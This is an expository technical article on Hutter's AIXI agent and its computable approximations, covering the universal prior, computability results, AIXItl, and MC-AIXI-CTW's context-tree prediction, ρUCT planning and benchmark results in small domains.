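# Computable approximations of AIXI compared with language-model agents

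## What AIXI is and why it cannot be run

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent. The agent starts with no knowledge of its surroundings, learns to predict them from experience, and picks the actions that should bring it the most reward. Hutter (2000) introduced the definition in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*. The name joins "AI" to the Greek letter ξ (xi), Hutter's symbol for the agent's model of the world. No computer can run AIXI, so researchers have defined and built weaker agents that keep part of the design. Today's language-model agents are pretrained language models run in a loop with tools and memory. Whether they also approximate AIXI depends on what the definition requires and which of those requirements a real program can drop.

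### Actions, percepts and value

Hutter's setting is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards rather than from examples of correct answers. In each time cycle $t$, the agent outputs an action $a_t$, and the environment returns an observation $o_t$ (a camera image, say) and a numerical reward $r_t$. The observation and reward together form a percept, $x_t$. Most rewards can be zero. For example, a chess-playing agent might get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 after every other move.

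Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010) define the remaining terms in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*. A history is the full sequence of actions, observations and rewards so far. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of the next percept, given the history and the latest action. The only restriction is that an action cannot alter earlier percepts. Veness and colleagues define a policy as a function that maps each history to a single action, and AIXI's own policy is of this kind. Describing later agents requires a wider definition, in which a policy gives the probability of each action, given the history. Under that definition, a policy like AIXI's puts all the probability on one action. Many reinforcement learning methods need a manageable set of states that the agent visits repeatedly. Hutter did not assume such a set and instead treated the whole history as the state, so no state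 ever occurs twice.

The value of a policy is its expected total reward from now on, in a given environment and after a given history. An endless sum of rewards may have no finite total, so the definition needs either a last cycle $m$, the agent's lifetime, or discounting. Discounting multiplies the reward of each cycle by a weight, with weights that shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. If the weight falls by 1% per cycle, a reward 100 cycles away counts for about 37% as much as the same reward now. Hutter was uneasy about a fixed discount rate because it effectively brings back a horizon. He preferred weights that fall as a power of the cycle number $t$, which make the agent look further ahead as it gets older, roughly as people do.

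### From one known environment to all computable ones

Suppose first that the agent knows its environment exactly. Pulling a lever always gives a reward of 1. Pressing a button gives no reward, but half the time it unlocks a drawer from which the agent can collect 5 on the next cycle. With two cycles left, pulling the lever twice gives a total of 2. If the agent presses the button instead, it can then collect 5 if the drawer unlocks or pull the lever for 1 if it doesn't. The average is 3, so pressing the button is better. This calculation, called expectimax, takes the best action when the agent chooses and an average when the environment responds, in the order these happen. With a known environment and unlimited computing time, expectimax solves the problem completely.

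Now suppose the agent does not know whether the button works. It has two candidate environments: in one the button unlocks the drawer half the time, in the other it never does. A Bayesian mixture handles this with a weighted average of the candidates' predictions,

$$\xi(x_{1:n}\mid a_{1:n})=\sum_{\rho} w_\rho\,\rho(x_{1:n}\mid a_{1:n}),$$

where $\rho$ runs over the candidate environments, $w_\rho$ is the starting weight of each, and $\rho(x_{1:n}\mid a_{1:n})$ is the probability it gives to the percepts $x_1$ to $x_n$ if the agent takes actions $a_1$ to $a_n$. After each percept, Bayes' rule multiplies every weight by the probability that the candidate had given to that percept, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. Start the two candidates at one half each. After three presses and no drawer, the working-button candidate has gone from 1/2 to 1/9, because it gave that run of failures a probability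 of 1/8 and its rival gave it a probability of 1.

A mixture of environments is itself an environment, so the agent can use $\xi$ directly in expectimax. The search then also updates the weights along each imagined future. The agent can therefore choose an action solely for the information it provides, if that information would lead to enough reward later. At least when it plans far enough ahead, it explores as part of planning, without the separate exploration rule that other agents often need, such as occasionally taking a random action.

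The last step is to replace the short list of candidates by every program there is. For passive prediction, where the predictor only watches a sequence, Ray Solomonoff had already proposed such a mixture in 1964. Hutter extended it to environments that respond to actions. Each program $q$ gets the starting weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. This is the universal prior. A particular 10-bit program starts with a weight of about one in a thousand and a 30-bit program with about one in a billion, so simple explanations get a head start and nothing starts at zero. The result fits on one line, which Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives as follows (with $t$ here for the current cycle):

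$$a_t:=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{o_t r_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_t+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The last sum goes over all programs $q$ that, when $U$ runs them on the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, output exactly the percepts $o_1r_1$ to $o_mr_m$. Part of that sequence is the real past and the rest is one imagined future. The sum of the weights $2^{-\ell(q)}$ is the plausibility of that future. The square bracket contains the reward the agent would collect in it, from the current cycle $t$ to the last cycle $m$. The alternating sums and maxima are expectimax again, averaging over the percepts and taking the best action at each cycle up to $m$. "Arg max" means that the agent carries out the action that attains the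 first maximum. Learning needs no separate term because the last sum excludes any program whose output doesn't match the real past. Noisy environments need no special treatment because a noisy environment is equivalent to a mixture of deterministic ones.

Veness and colleagues reproduce a general bound on the prediction error of Bayesian mixtures. The error in each cycle is the squared difference between the mixture's probabilities and the true ones. For any candidate $\rho$ with weight $w_\rho$ in the mixture, the expected total error over the agent's lifetime is at most $-\ln w_\rho$ plus a term for how far $\rho$ is from the truth. This extra term vanishes when the true environment is a candidate with positive weight, a condition known as a grain of truth. For AIXI the bound becomes $K(\mu)\ln 2$, where $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program for the true environment $\mu$. If that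 program is 1,000 bits long, the expected total squared error is at most about 693, however long the agent runs.

The convergence result is a strong guarantee about prediction but a weaker one about action. It holds along the history that actually happens and does not cover the futures the agent imagined and avoided, which expectimax compares when choosing an action. Hutter noted that the bound does not imply that AIXI's actions approach those of an agent that knew the environment from the start. By 2012 he could list a few proven results about AIXI's behaviour, including that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some, but he wrote that stronger results would be desirable.

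All of these results count cycles of interaction, not computing time. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) illustrates the difference with RSA encryption. Recovering an encrypted message means factoring a huge number, which is extremely slow, but the program that does it is short. AIXI therefore has very little to learn before it can read the message, and the time it spends factoring is not counted.

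### What is slow and what is impossible

Expectimax alone quickly becomes infeasible as the lookahead grows. With 4 actions and 16 possible percepts, each cycle of lookahead multiplies the number of branches by 64, so six cycles give $64^6$, or about 69 billion. At a billion branches a second, one decision would take a little over a minute with six cycles of lookahead and about 150,000 years with twelve. Sixteen is also very few percepts, since a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has $2^{100}$ possible values.

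Every branch also needs a probability from the mixture. Computing it requires a sum over infinitely many programs, some of which never finish, and no general method can identify which ones.

A computable approximation can simplify AIXI in three ways. It can restrict the class of environments from all programs to a family that a computer can handle. It can make the Bayesian update inexact, for instance by sampling a few programs or by training a neural network to imitate the mixture's predictions. Or it can plan less thoroughly than expectimax does, by using a shorter horizon, sampling possible futures, or not searching at all. These choices are largely independent. Veness and colleagues, for example, drastically restricted the class, kept the update over that class exact with the context tree weighting algorithm, and planned by sampling possible futures.

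Some loss in prediction is unavoidable for any computable approximation of AIXI. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, summarizes an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam made in 1963. Given any computable predictor of binary sequences, we can build a sequence by computing the predictor's probabilities for 0 and 1 at each step, then writing down a bit to which it gave no more than one half. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, but the predictor never comes to predict it well. So no computable predictor succeeds on all computable sequences. Sterkenburg adds that even the uncomputable mixture assumes that the world generates its data computably. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, call the corresponding assumption for AIXI rather weak because the class of environments is so large, which seems fair.

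Leike and Hutter apply the same kind of argument to agents. If some program computed AIXI's policy, one could write an environment that runs this program alongside the agent. The environment would give reward 0 as long as the agent does what the program predicts, and reward 1 in every cycle after the first deviation. This environment is computable, so it has some positive weight $w$ in AIXI's mixture. AIXI, following its policy, would receive only zeros and learn to expect them, until the value it assigns to its best course of action falls below $w$. But deviating would have a value of at least $w$, because the environment fits the history perfectly and gives reward 1 forever after a deviation. The best course of action cannot have a lower value than another available one, so no such program exists.

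### How far from computable

Many uncomputable things can still be usefully approximated, and the weakest condition for this is limit computability. A quantity is limit computable if some program outputs a sequence of guesses that converges to it. One can stop the program at any time and take its current guess, but one never learns whether that guess is already close. Leike and Hutter hold that an ideal agent should at least be limit computable, since an ideal that no ordinary computation can approach is useless as a guide to practice.

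AIXI, as Hutter originally defined it for an infinite horizon, is not limit computable. Hutter himself had incorrectly described it as limit computable as late as 2012.

One difficulty is ties between actions. In the example with the lever and the doubtful button, with starting weights of one half and two cycles left, the button has a 1/4 chance of opening the drawer. Pressing it is worth $\tfrac14\cdot 5+\tfrac34\cdot 1=2$, the same as pulling the lever twice. Either action is equally good, but when the two values are limits of endless approximations, establishing that they are equal is harder than finding out which is larger, since no finite number of matching digits proves equality.

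The other cause is that environments can end. A program may loop forever and never return the next percept, so the mixture's probabilities can add up to less than 1. The missing probability acts like a chance that the environment ends. The original infinite-horizon definition of value counts only rewards in futures that go on forever, which makes value hard to compute and also leads to odd choices. Leike and Hutter describe an environment with two actions. One gives a reward of 1 and ends the environment, while the other gives a tiny reward and lets it continue with no further reward. An agent using the original definition picks the second.

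Leike and Hutter address each cause with a separate change. They define value recursively, as the next reward plus the value of what follows, so that rewards count even if the world stops afterwards. They also ask only for an ε-optimal policy, one whose value stays within some small ε of the best possible after every history, which makes ties harmless. With both changes, AIXI with an infinite horizon has a limit-computable version. With a finite lifetime, ε-optimality alone is enough. Settling for ε-optimality gives up little, because ε may shrink towards zero at any computable rate as the agent ages.

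Leike and Hutter's proof that AIXI is not limit computable covers only the infinite-horizon definition and particular choices of the universal machine. For every universal machine, they prove the weaker result that AIXI is not computable.

None of this makes the agent runnable. Hutter had already dismissed computability in the limit as having no direct practical use, because the convergence is extremely slow.

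### AIXItl, the first computable version

Hutter's own answer was AIXItl, in which $t$ now stands for a limit on computing steps per cycle and $l$ for a limit on program length in bits. He rejected the obvious construction, which would restrict the mixture to environment programs within these limits and leave the rest of AIXI unchanged. The agent would still have to run the full expectimax search, and the most one could show is that it beats other agents that plan by brute force. Hutter remarked that a brute-force chess player with a reasonable time limit is very poor.

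AIXItl searches over policies instead. Each candidate is a program that reads the history and outputs an action together with a number, its estimate of the reward it will collect from here on. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Of course a useless program could print an enormous number, so Hutter admits only programs for which there is a mathematical proof that the estimate never exceeds the true expected reward, as measured by AIXI's full mixture. He names this property "valid approximation". The algorithm runs as follows:

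1. Before the first cycle, write out every string of $l_P$ bits, check which of them are proofs that some program is a valid approximation, and keep those programs.
2. Discard every program longer than $l$ bits.
3. In each cycle, run all remaining programs on the history for at most $t$ steps each. A program that does not finish gets the estimate 0.
4. Carry out the action of the program with the highest estimate, receive the next percept, and return to step 3.

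There are about $2^l$ programs of up to $l$ bits, so a cycle takes on the order of $t\cdot 2^l$ steps. With $t=1{,}000$ and a computer that does a billion steps a second, an action takes one second for $l=20$, which allows about a million programs. For $l=50$ it takes 36 years. For $l=100$, the length of about a dozen characters of text, it takes roughly three million times the age of the universe. The proof search adds a one-time setup on the order of $l_P^2\cdot 2^{l_P}$ steps, and proofs are typically much longer than the programs they are about. Even at $l_P=200$, the setup takes some $10^{64}$ steps.

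An optimality theorem guarantees that AIXItl ranks at least as high as any program that has length at most $l$, uses at most $t$ steps per cycle and has a proof of validity of at most $l_P$ bits. Hutter interprets this to mean that if a computable solution to the problem of AI exists, AIXItl is such a solution, up to a very large constant factor. But the ranking compares estimates that are only lower bounds, so a program that acts very well but cannot justify its actions with a high provable estimate ranks below a worse program that can. Valid programs are excluded if their validity is unprovable or if the proof is longer than $l_P$ bits. And since the top-ranked program may change from cycle to cycle, one program may have to continue a plan that another began. Hutter listed all of these limitations. He thought that a direct implementation might at best work in toy environments, and that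 removing the factor $2^l$ without giving up universality would almost certainly be very hard.

A later proposal removes the length limit. In *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl*, Katayama (2018) addresses three obstacles to computing AIXI: programs that loop forever, the infinite number of programs, and exact comparison of real numbers. His agent, UCAI, writes its candidate environments in a programming language in which every program is certain to finish. It handles the infinite sum with exact real arithmetic, which produces the digits of a result one by one, to any precision on demand. Ties would still be a problem, so Katayama adds random digits far down in the prior weights, which avoids ties with probability 1. By Putnam's argument, such a language must leave out some computable environments. Katayama accepts this because the language can still simulate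 any Turing machine with a time limit. (He describes AIXItl's limits as limits on environment programs, which fits the construction Hutter rejected better than the one Hutter adopted.) UCAI's advantage is theoretical, since being computable to any precision does not make it fast.

### Small versions that did run

Other early work gave up universality or exactness to get a computation that could finish. Hutter's 2012 survey mentions a Monte Carlo method from 2008 that samples programs at random, favouring short ones, and uses the sample in place of the full mixture.

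*Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) uses a very small environment. Its agent repeatedly plays a game with two moves per player, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, against the same opponent. The agent assumes that the opponent's next move depends only on the previous round. For opponents of this kind, the Bayesian mixture reduces to counting. The probability of a response is one plus the number of times it has followed the same situation, divided by two plus the number of times that situation has occurred. The agent plans with plain expectimax, looking about eight rounds ahead.

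The agent quickly learned to cooperate with "tit for tat", an opponent that copies the agent's last move, though defecting earns more in any single round. It also learned to cooperate with an opponent that requires two cooperative moves in a row before cooperating, but never with one that requires three. Poland and Hutter attribute this failure to the planning. Cooperating three times in a row gives up reward at first, the mixture assigns a low probability to this leading to higher rewards later, and the search must go exponentially deep beyond that point before the predicted rewards make up for the loss. In another game, Stag Hunt, where not cooperating still earns a fairly good reward, the agent failed even against the opponent that requires two. It learned to cooperate when Poland and Hutter let it look nine rounds ahead instead of eight.

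## MC-AIXI-CTW: context trees and sampled planning

Poland and Hutter's agent assumed its opponent looked back one round, and it searched every possible future about eight rounds deep. MC-AIXI-CTW also combines a Bayesian mixture for prediction with a lookahead search for planning, but its algorithms can handle much larger problems. Joel Veness, Kee Siong Ng, Marcus Hutter, William Uther and David Silver first described it in 2009 and published the full journal version in 2011. "MC" stands for Monte Carlo, because the planner samples possible futures at random. "CTW" stands for context tree weighting, a prediction algorithm that Frans Willems, Yuri Shtarkov and Tjalling Tjalkens introduced in 1995. Using the same program with a few settings changed for each task, Veness and colleagues got near-optimal play in eight small domains and reasonable play in a version of Pac-Man.

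### Predicting one bit at a time

The predictor treats the history as one long string of bits. Each task fixes how many bits an action, an observation and a reward take up. In Kuhn poker, a game with three cards, these numbers are 1, 4 and 3. Predicting a percept there means predicting seven bits in a row, each with the help of the ones before it. (Where rewards can be negative, a constant offset makes them fit an unsigned binary number.)

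The basic building block is the KT estimator, named after Krichevsky and Trofimov, which estimates the bias of a coin from the flips so far. After $a$ zeros and $b$ ones, it gives the next bit a probability of

$$\Pr(1)=\frac{b+\tfrac12}{a+b+1}$$

of being 1. The estimate starts at 1/2 and rises to 3/4 after a single 1, but the added halves keep it from ever reaching 0 or 1. The formula is itself a Bayesian mixture. It averages over coins of every possible bias, with starting weights that lean towards strongly biased coins.

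Take the bits 010101. Multiplying the estimator's six successive predictions gives

$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac38\cdot\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac5{12}=\tfrac{5}{1024},$$

or about 0.5%. A fair coin would produce the string with probability 1/64, about 1.6%, so here the estimator does worse than plain guessing. It only counts zeros and ones and misses the alternation.

A prediction suffix tree can capture such a pattern because it keeps separate counts for different recent pasts, or contexts. For example, a tree might have three leaves, for histories that end in 1, 10 and 00, each with its own KT estimator. After 1110, the prediction comes from the leaf for 10, and only that leaf's counts change when the next bit arrives.

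Now suppose the string 010101 follows a 1. A tree that splits once, on the previous bit, assigns every 0 in the string to the leaf for histories ending in 1, and every 1 to the leaf for histories ending in 0. Each leaf receives three identical bits, which have a KT probability of $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac56=\tfrac5{16}$. The probability of the whole string is the product of the two leaf probabilities, 25/256, or about 10%, which is 20 times the figure without context.

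With a maximum depth of 1, there are only two trees, one with the split and one without. If each starts with a weight of one half, Bayes' rule raises the weight of the split to 20/21 after the six bits. The string ends in 1, and the counts for that context are three zeros and no ones, so the tree with the split gives another 0 a probability of 7/8. The tree without the split gives it 1/2. The weighted average is

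$$\tfrac{20}{21}\cdot\tfrac78+\tfrac1{21}\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac67.$$

### Averaging over every tree

CTW computes the exact weighted average over all trees up to the maximum depth, even when there are far too many to list. There are 5 trees of depth at most 2, 26 of depth at most 3 and 458,330 of depth at most 5. For a maximum depth of 96, which Veness and colleagues used in most of their domains, the number of trees has more than $10^{28}$ digits.

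It does so with a single large tree that has a node for every context of up to $D$ bits, where $D$ is the maximum depth, and KT counts at every node. (In practice the program creates a node only when its context first occurs.) Each node $n$ gets a weighted probability

$$P_w^{n}=\begin{cases}\Pr_{\mathrm{kt}}^{n} & \text{at depth } D,\\[2pt] \tfrac12\Pr_{\mathrm{kt}}^{n}+\tfrac12\,P_w^{n0}\,P_w^{n1} & \text{above it.}\end{cases}$$

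Here $\Pr_{\mathrm{kt}}^{n}$ is the KT probability of the bits that occurred in context $n$, and $n0$ and $n1$ are the two contexts that reach one bit further back. The term with $\Pr_{\mathrm{kt}}^{n}$ covers the trees that stop at node $n$, and the product covers the trees that split it. Expanding the formula at the root produces one term for every possible tree, so the root's value is the full mixture.

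In the example, the root has the value $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac5{1024}+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac5{16}\cdot\tfrac5{16}=\tfrac{105}{2048}$. If the next bit is 0, the value becomes $\tfrac{90}{2048}$, and the ratio of the new value to the old is again 6/7. A new bit affects only the nodes on the path for the current context, so at a depth of 96, each bit affects 97 nodes, however long the history is.

The factors of one half also determine the starting weights. One can encode a tree by walking through it from the root, writing 1 for every split and 0 for every leaf above the maximum depth. Leaves at the maximum depth need no digit because they can't split further. Each digit contributes a factor of one half. If the maximum depth is 3, the three-leaf tree above has the code 10100, so its starting weight is $2^{-5}$, or 1/32. The weights of all trees add up to 1. Like AIXI's prior, this one gives more weight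 to shorter descriptions, but it describes trees rather than programs.

### From a bit predictor to a model of the environment

Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens designed CTW for sequences that the predictor does not influence. An agent needs the probability of a percept *given* its action. Veness and colleagues therefore add the bits of each action to the history without updating any KT counts, so predictions of the next percept can depend on the action, but the trees never learn to predict actions. This produces a mixture of environments of the kind AIXI requires.

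The 2011 version also uses a separate context tree for each bit of the percept. With a single tree, the same leaf may have to predict a reward bit at one moment and an observation bit at another if the recent bits look alike. The tree for bit $i$ has depth $D+i-1$, so it covers the same stretch of history as the others plus the bits of the current percept that the agent has already predicted. The average over all combinations of trees stays exact because it is the product of the averages for the individual bits.

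How many cycles the agent remembers depends on how many bits each cycle takes. A context-tree depth of 96 covers 24 cycles in a 4-by-4 grid world, where each cycle takes four bits, but fewer than four cycles in Pac-Man, where each takes 26.

The predictor works well when a fixed rule determines the next percept's probabilities from the last few cycles and the trees are deep enough to cover those cycles. Veness and colleagues show that the expected total squared error then grows at most with the logarithm of the number of cycles, so the average error per cycle goes to zero. Strictly speaking, the mixture has no grain of truth, meaning it does not contain the true environment, because the true probabilities are fixed while every KT estimate keeps shifting with new data. The logarithmic term comes from having to estimate those probabilities.

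### Planning by sampling

The planner, ρUCT, adapts an algorithm called UCT, which Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published in 2006 and which worked well in programs for the board game Go. UCT builds a search tree out of simulated futures and concentrates on the promising ones. ρUCT uses whole histories where UCT uses states, and draws its simulated percepts from a learned model $\rho$, in this case the context trees. To choose one action, it repeats four steps until its time runs out:

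1. Selection: starting from the real history, it moves down the search tree. Where the agent acts, it takes the action with the highest score (defined below). Where the environment responds, it draws a percept from the context trees, bit by bit.
2. Expansion: when it reaches a history that is not yet in the search tree, it adds a node for it.
3. Playout: from there on it picks actions uniformly at random, and continues to draw percepts, up to the horizon.
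4. Backup: at every node along the path, it updates the average reward that simulations have collected from that node onwards.

The agent then takes the action with the highest average, apart from occasional random exploration. During selection, the score of action $a$ after history $h$ is

$$\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m(\beta-\alpha)}+C\sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}}.$$

$\hat V(ha)$ is the average reward of the simulations that took action $a$ after history $h$. It is scaled by dividing by $m(\beta-\alpha)$, where $m$ is the number of cycles left to the horizon and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the smallest and largest possible rewards. $T(h)$ counts how often the search has visited the history, and $T(ha)$ counts how often it has tried the action there. The second term is a bonus for rarely tried actions, and the constant $C$ sets its size. Suppose $C$ is 1 and the search has run 100 simulations, 90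 with an action whose scaled average is 0.6 and 10 with an action whose scaled average is 0.5. Their scores are about 0.83 and 1.18, so the next simulation tries the action with the lower average. The search tries any untried action before repeating one.

During a simulation, the context trees update on the simulated percepts as if they were real, and the program reverses these updates afterwards. The simulated agent therefore learns from these percepts, so ρUCT, like AIXI, can favour an action for the information it would provide.

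Random playouts are crude, so in a preliminary experiment Veness and colleagues trained a CTW predictor on the actions ρUCT chose and used its predictions in the playouts. This clearly improved results in one of the mazes, and they report similar behaviour in the other domains they tried.

As the number of simulations grows, ρUCT's estimate should converge to the exact expectimax value with probability 1. Veness and colleagues took this result from Kocsis and Szepesvári. Shah, Xie and Xu pointed out in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2019) that the original proof is incomplete. One step needs a form of independence that fails here, because the rewards at a node depend on what the search has already found further down the tree. Their repair replaces the logarithmic bonus with one that grows as $T(h)^{1/4}/T(ha)^{1/2}$. *Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic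 State Transitions* (2025) extends the repaired analysis to environments with random transitions, the usual setting for ρUCT.

ρUCT has the old bonus, so the repaired proofs don't strictly apply to it. Convergence in the limit is probably safe all the same. The search never stops trying any action, and once the estimates below a node have settled, it tries the worse actions more and more rarely. The real gap is a valid bound on how long this takes.

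The search can take extremely long to find the best plan. Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, analyse a chain of $D$ decisions in which the agent can stop or continue at each step. Stopping earns a moderate reward that shrinks with every step, and only continuing to the end earns the full reward of 1. Early simulations make stopping look better, and the search needs an enormous number of further simulations to correct this. For a bonus of the same form as in Shah and colleagues' repair, the bound at $D=40$ is at least $2^{65536}$ simulations, although an exhaustive search would have to check only about $2^{40}$ paths. For the original UCT, the bound grows even faster with $D$. Veness and colleagues never looked more than 12 cycles ahead, which limits the problem, but this kind of planner still has difficulty finding a plan whose reward comes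 only at the last step.

### The action rule beside AIXI's

If ρUCT had unlimited time, the agent would follow the second of these two rules, where $k$ is the last cycle it looks ahead to:

$$\text{AIXI:}\quad \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{x_t}\cdots\max_{a_k}\sum_{x_k}\,[r_t+\cdots+r_k]\sum_{\rho}2^{-K(\rho)}\,\rho(x_{1:k}\mid a_{1:k})$$

$$\text{MC-AIXI-CTW:}\quad \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{x_t}\cdots\max_{a_k}\sum_{x_k}\,[r_t+\cdots+r_k]\sum_{M}2^{-\Gamma(M)}\,\Pr(x_{1:k}\mid M,a_{1:k})$$

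The two rules are identical to the left of the last sum. In AIXI's last sum, $\rho$ runs over all computable environments (and some that are only computable in the limit), and $K(\rho)$ is the length of the shortest program for $\rho$. In MC-AIXI-CTW's, $M$ runs over all combinations of suffix trees, one tree per percept bit, and $\Gamma(M)$ is the total length of their codes.

Because of the change in the last sum, the agent is no longer universal. For example, an environment could give a reward on every prime-numbered cycle. A short program can do this, so AIXI would learn the pattern quickly. But no suffix tree of bounded depth can represent it, because the recent bits don't determine the current cycle number.

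The agent also replaces exact expectimax with sampled futures, between 250 and 25,000 per action in the experiments below. It looks only 2 to 12 cycles ahead, whereas AIXI plans to the end of its life. The short horizon undermines exploration, because an agent that looks 5 cycles ahead places no value on information that would increase its reward only after 50. Veness and colleagues therefore added random actions during learning, with a probability that falls over time. In Pac-Man the probability starts near 1 and is still about 37% after 100,000 cycles and 8% after 250,000.

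"A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation" also argues that the agent's average reward approaches the best possible one over a long enough life, in environments that depend only on recent cycles and where no mistake is irreversible. The paper acknowledges that the argument is not completely rigorous, because the KT estimator introduces uncountably many models and the underlying theorem covers only countable mixtures. The theorem also assumes that the agent plans over its whole remaining life, but the program in the experiments used a short fixed horizon, so the theorem does not guarantee the results below.

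### Eight small domains

The agent started each experiment with no knowledge of the rules. It went through a learning phase with random exploration, followed by 5,000 test cycles without exploration. The table lists the resources the agent needed to come close to the best possible score in each domain, and the average reward it then earned per cycle. All experiments ran on one workstation with eight processor cores.

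| Domain | Percept bits (observation + reward) | Tree depth | Horizon | Cycles of experience | Simulations per action | Seconds per action | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-D maze | 1 + 1 | 32 | 10 | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 4 + 5 | 96 | 8 | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 |
| Tiger | 2 + 7 | 96 | 5 | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 |
| Extended Tiger | 3 + 8 | 96 | 4 | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 |
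| 4×4 grid | 1 + 1 | 96 | 12 | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 18 + 3 | 64 | 9 | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 2 + 2 | 32 | 4 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker | 4 + 3 | 42 | 2 | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

The mazes test whether the agent can work out where it is from what it has done. The 1-D maze is a row of four cells that all look the same, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the third. In the cheese maze, a mouse sees only which of the four neighbouring cells are walls, so up to three cells look the same to it. The mouse gets 10 for finding the cheese, −1 for each ordinary move and −10 for bumping into a wall.

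The 4×4 grid also gives no useful observations. The agent earns a reward of 1 for entering the bottom right corner, which then teleports it to a random other cell. An agent that could see its position would need 3.2 moves on average to get back and would earn 0.31 per cycle. One that can't see its position and alternates right and down needs about 4.1 moves and earns 0.24 per cycle, the same as the learning agent.

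In Tiger, the agent must decide how much information to gather before acting. A tiger is behind one of two doors and a pot of gold is behind the other. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100, and opening the other gives 10. Listening gives −1 and indicates the tiger's position correctly 85% of the time. A good policy is to listen until one door has two more reports of the tiger than the other, then open the door with fewer reports. This policy averages about 1.08 per cycle. The agent averaged 1.12 over 5,000 cycles, which is consistent with this policy given chance variation.

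Extended Tiger was the clearest test of the planner. The agent starts seated on a chair and has to stand up before it can open a door, but listening helps only while it sits. The gold is worth 30. Veness and colleagues also ran the learned context trees with a simpler planner that builds no search tree and rates each action by the average result of simulations in which all later actions are random. It scored −0.97, against 3.97 for ρUCT. The simpler planner gives standing up a low rating because a random next action may well open the tiger's door. Its score is about what an agent would get by staying on the chair and listening forever.

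But in six of the eight domains, the two planners finished within 0.03 of each other. Veness and colleagues attribute this to their choice of modest domains, in which an accurate model matters more than planning several steps ahead. So the experiments are better evidence for the context trees than for the search.

Tic-tac-toe has by far the largest observations of the eight, with two bits for each of the nine squares. The opponent moves at random. The reward is 2 for a win, 1 for a draw, −2 for a loss and −3 for an illegal move. Winning every game in three moves would give 0.67 per cycle, so 0.60 is close to perfect. In the earlier, shorter paper *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010) report that the agent's main difficulty was learning not to play on occupied squares.

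Kuhn poker required the most experience, five million cycles. Each player puts in one chip, receives one of three cards and can either pass or bet another chip, so bluffing can be profitable. The opponent moves first and plays a game-theoretically optimal strategy, so the agent can win at most 1/18 of a chip (about 0.056) per round on average. An edge this small is hard to detect among wins and losses of one or two chips, which probably explains the slow learning.

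### Biased rock-paper-scissors

This game comes from *Universal Reinforcement Learning* (Farias, Moallemi and colleagues, 2007). A win earns 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The opponent's one weakness is that it plays rock again right after winning a round with rock. Otherwise it picks each move with probability 1/3.

In an ordinary round, every move has an expected reward of 0. But only scissors loses to rock, so only scissors can lead to a round in which the agent knows that rock is coming. The agent then plays paper and wins for certain, and the opponent goes back to random play. The best policy is therefore to play scissors normally and paper after losing to rock.

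If the agent plays scissors in every ordinary round, it loses to rock in a third of them. So an average of three ordinary rounds, with a total expected reward of 0, come before each certain win. The average reward is 1 point per four rounds, or 0.25 per round. No policy can do better, because ordinary rounds always average 0 and rounds with a predictable rock can't make up more than a quarter of all rounds unless the agent keeps losing to rock on purpose.

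MC-AIXI-CTW reached 0.25 after 10,000 cycles, while the simpler planner scored 0.20 with the same model. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) used the same game to compare MC-AIXI-CTW with AIQI-CTW, an agent that predicts its own returns.

### Two rival learners

Veness and colleagues compared their agent with two others that also learn from histories without knowing the rules. U-Tree, which Andrew McCallum developed in 1996, sorts histories into states with a suffix tree. It splits a state in two when a statistical test finds that the histories in it lead to different future rewards. This keeps the number of states small, so U-Tree can learn quickly. But it has no performance guarantee and can get stuck with a poor set of states.

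Active-LZ, an algorithm by Farias and colleagues, builds on Lempel-Ziv data compression. It splits the history into phrases, ending each one as soon as it differs from all earlier phrases. The context is the current phrase so far. For every context, the algorithm keeps counts of what came next and an estimate of future losses, and it usually takes the action with the lowest estimate. Farias and colleagues prove that the average loss converges to the optimum if the future depends only on some fixed number of recent cycles, even if the agent doesn't know that number. Convergence is slow because each phrase adds only one leaf to the tree of contexts, and the algorithm has almost no context at the start of each phrase.

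MC-AIXI-CTW matched or beat both rivals, Active-LZ and U-Tree, in all eight domains. Active-LZ kept improving but learned much more slowly. The 2010 paper reports that Active-LZ was still below the optimum in biased rock-paper-scissors after $10^8$ cycles, while an earlier form of MC-AIXI-CTW, with a single context tree, had reached it within $10^6$. Active-LZ has no results in tic-tac-toe because it has to go through every possible percept on each cycle, and the game has 19,683 observations. U-Tree did well in most domains, but its statistical tests were so slow that two days of computing covered only 50,000 cycles per domain.

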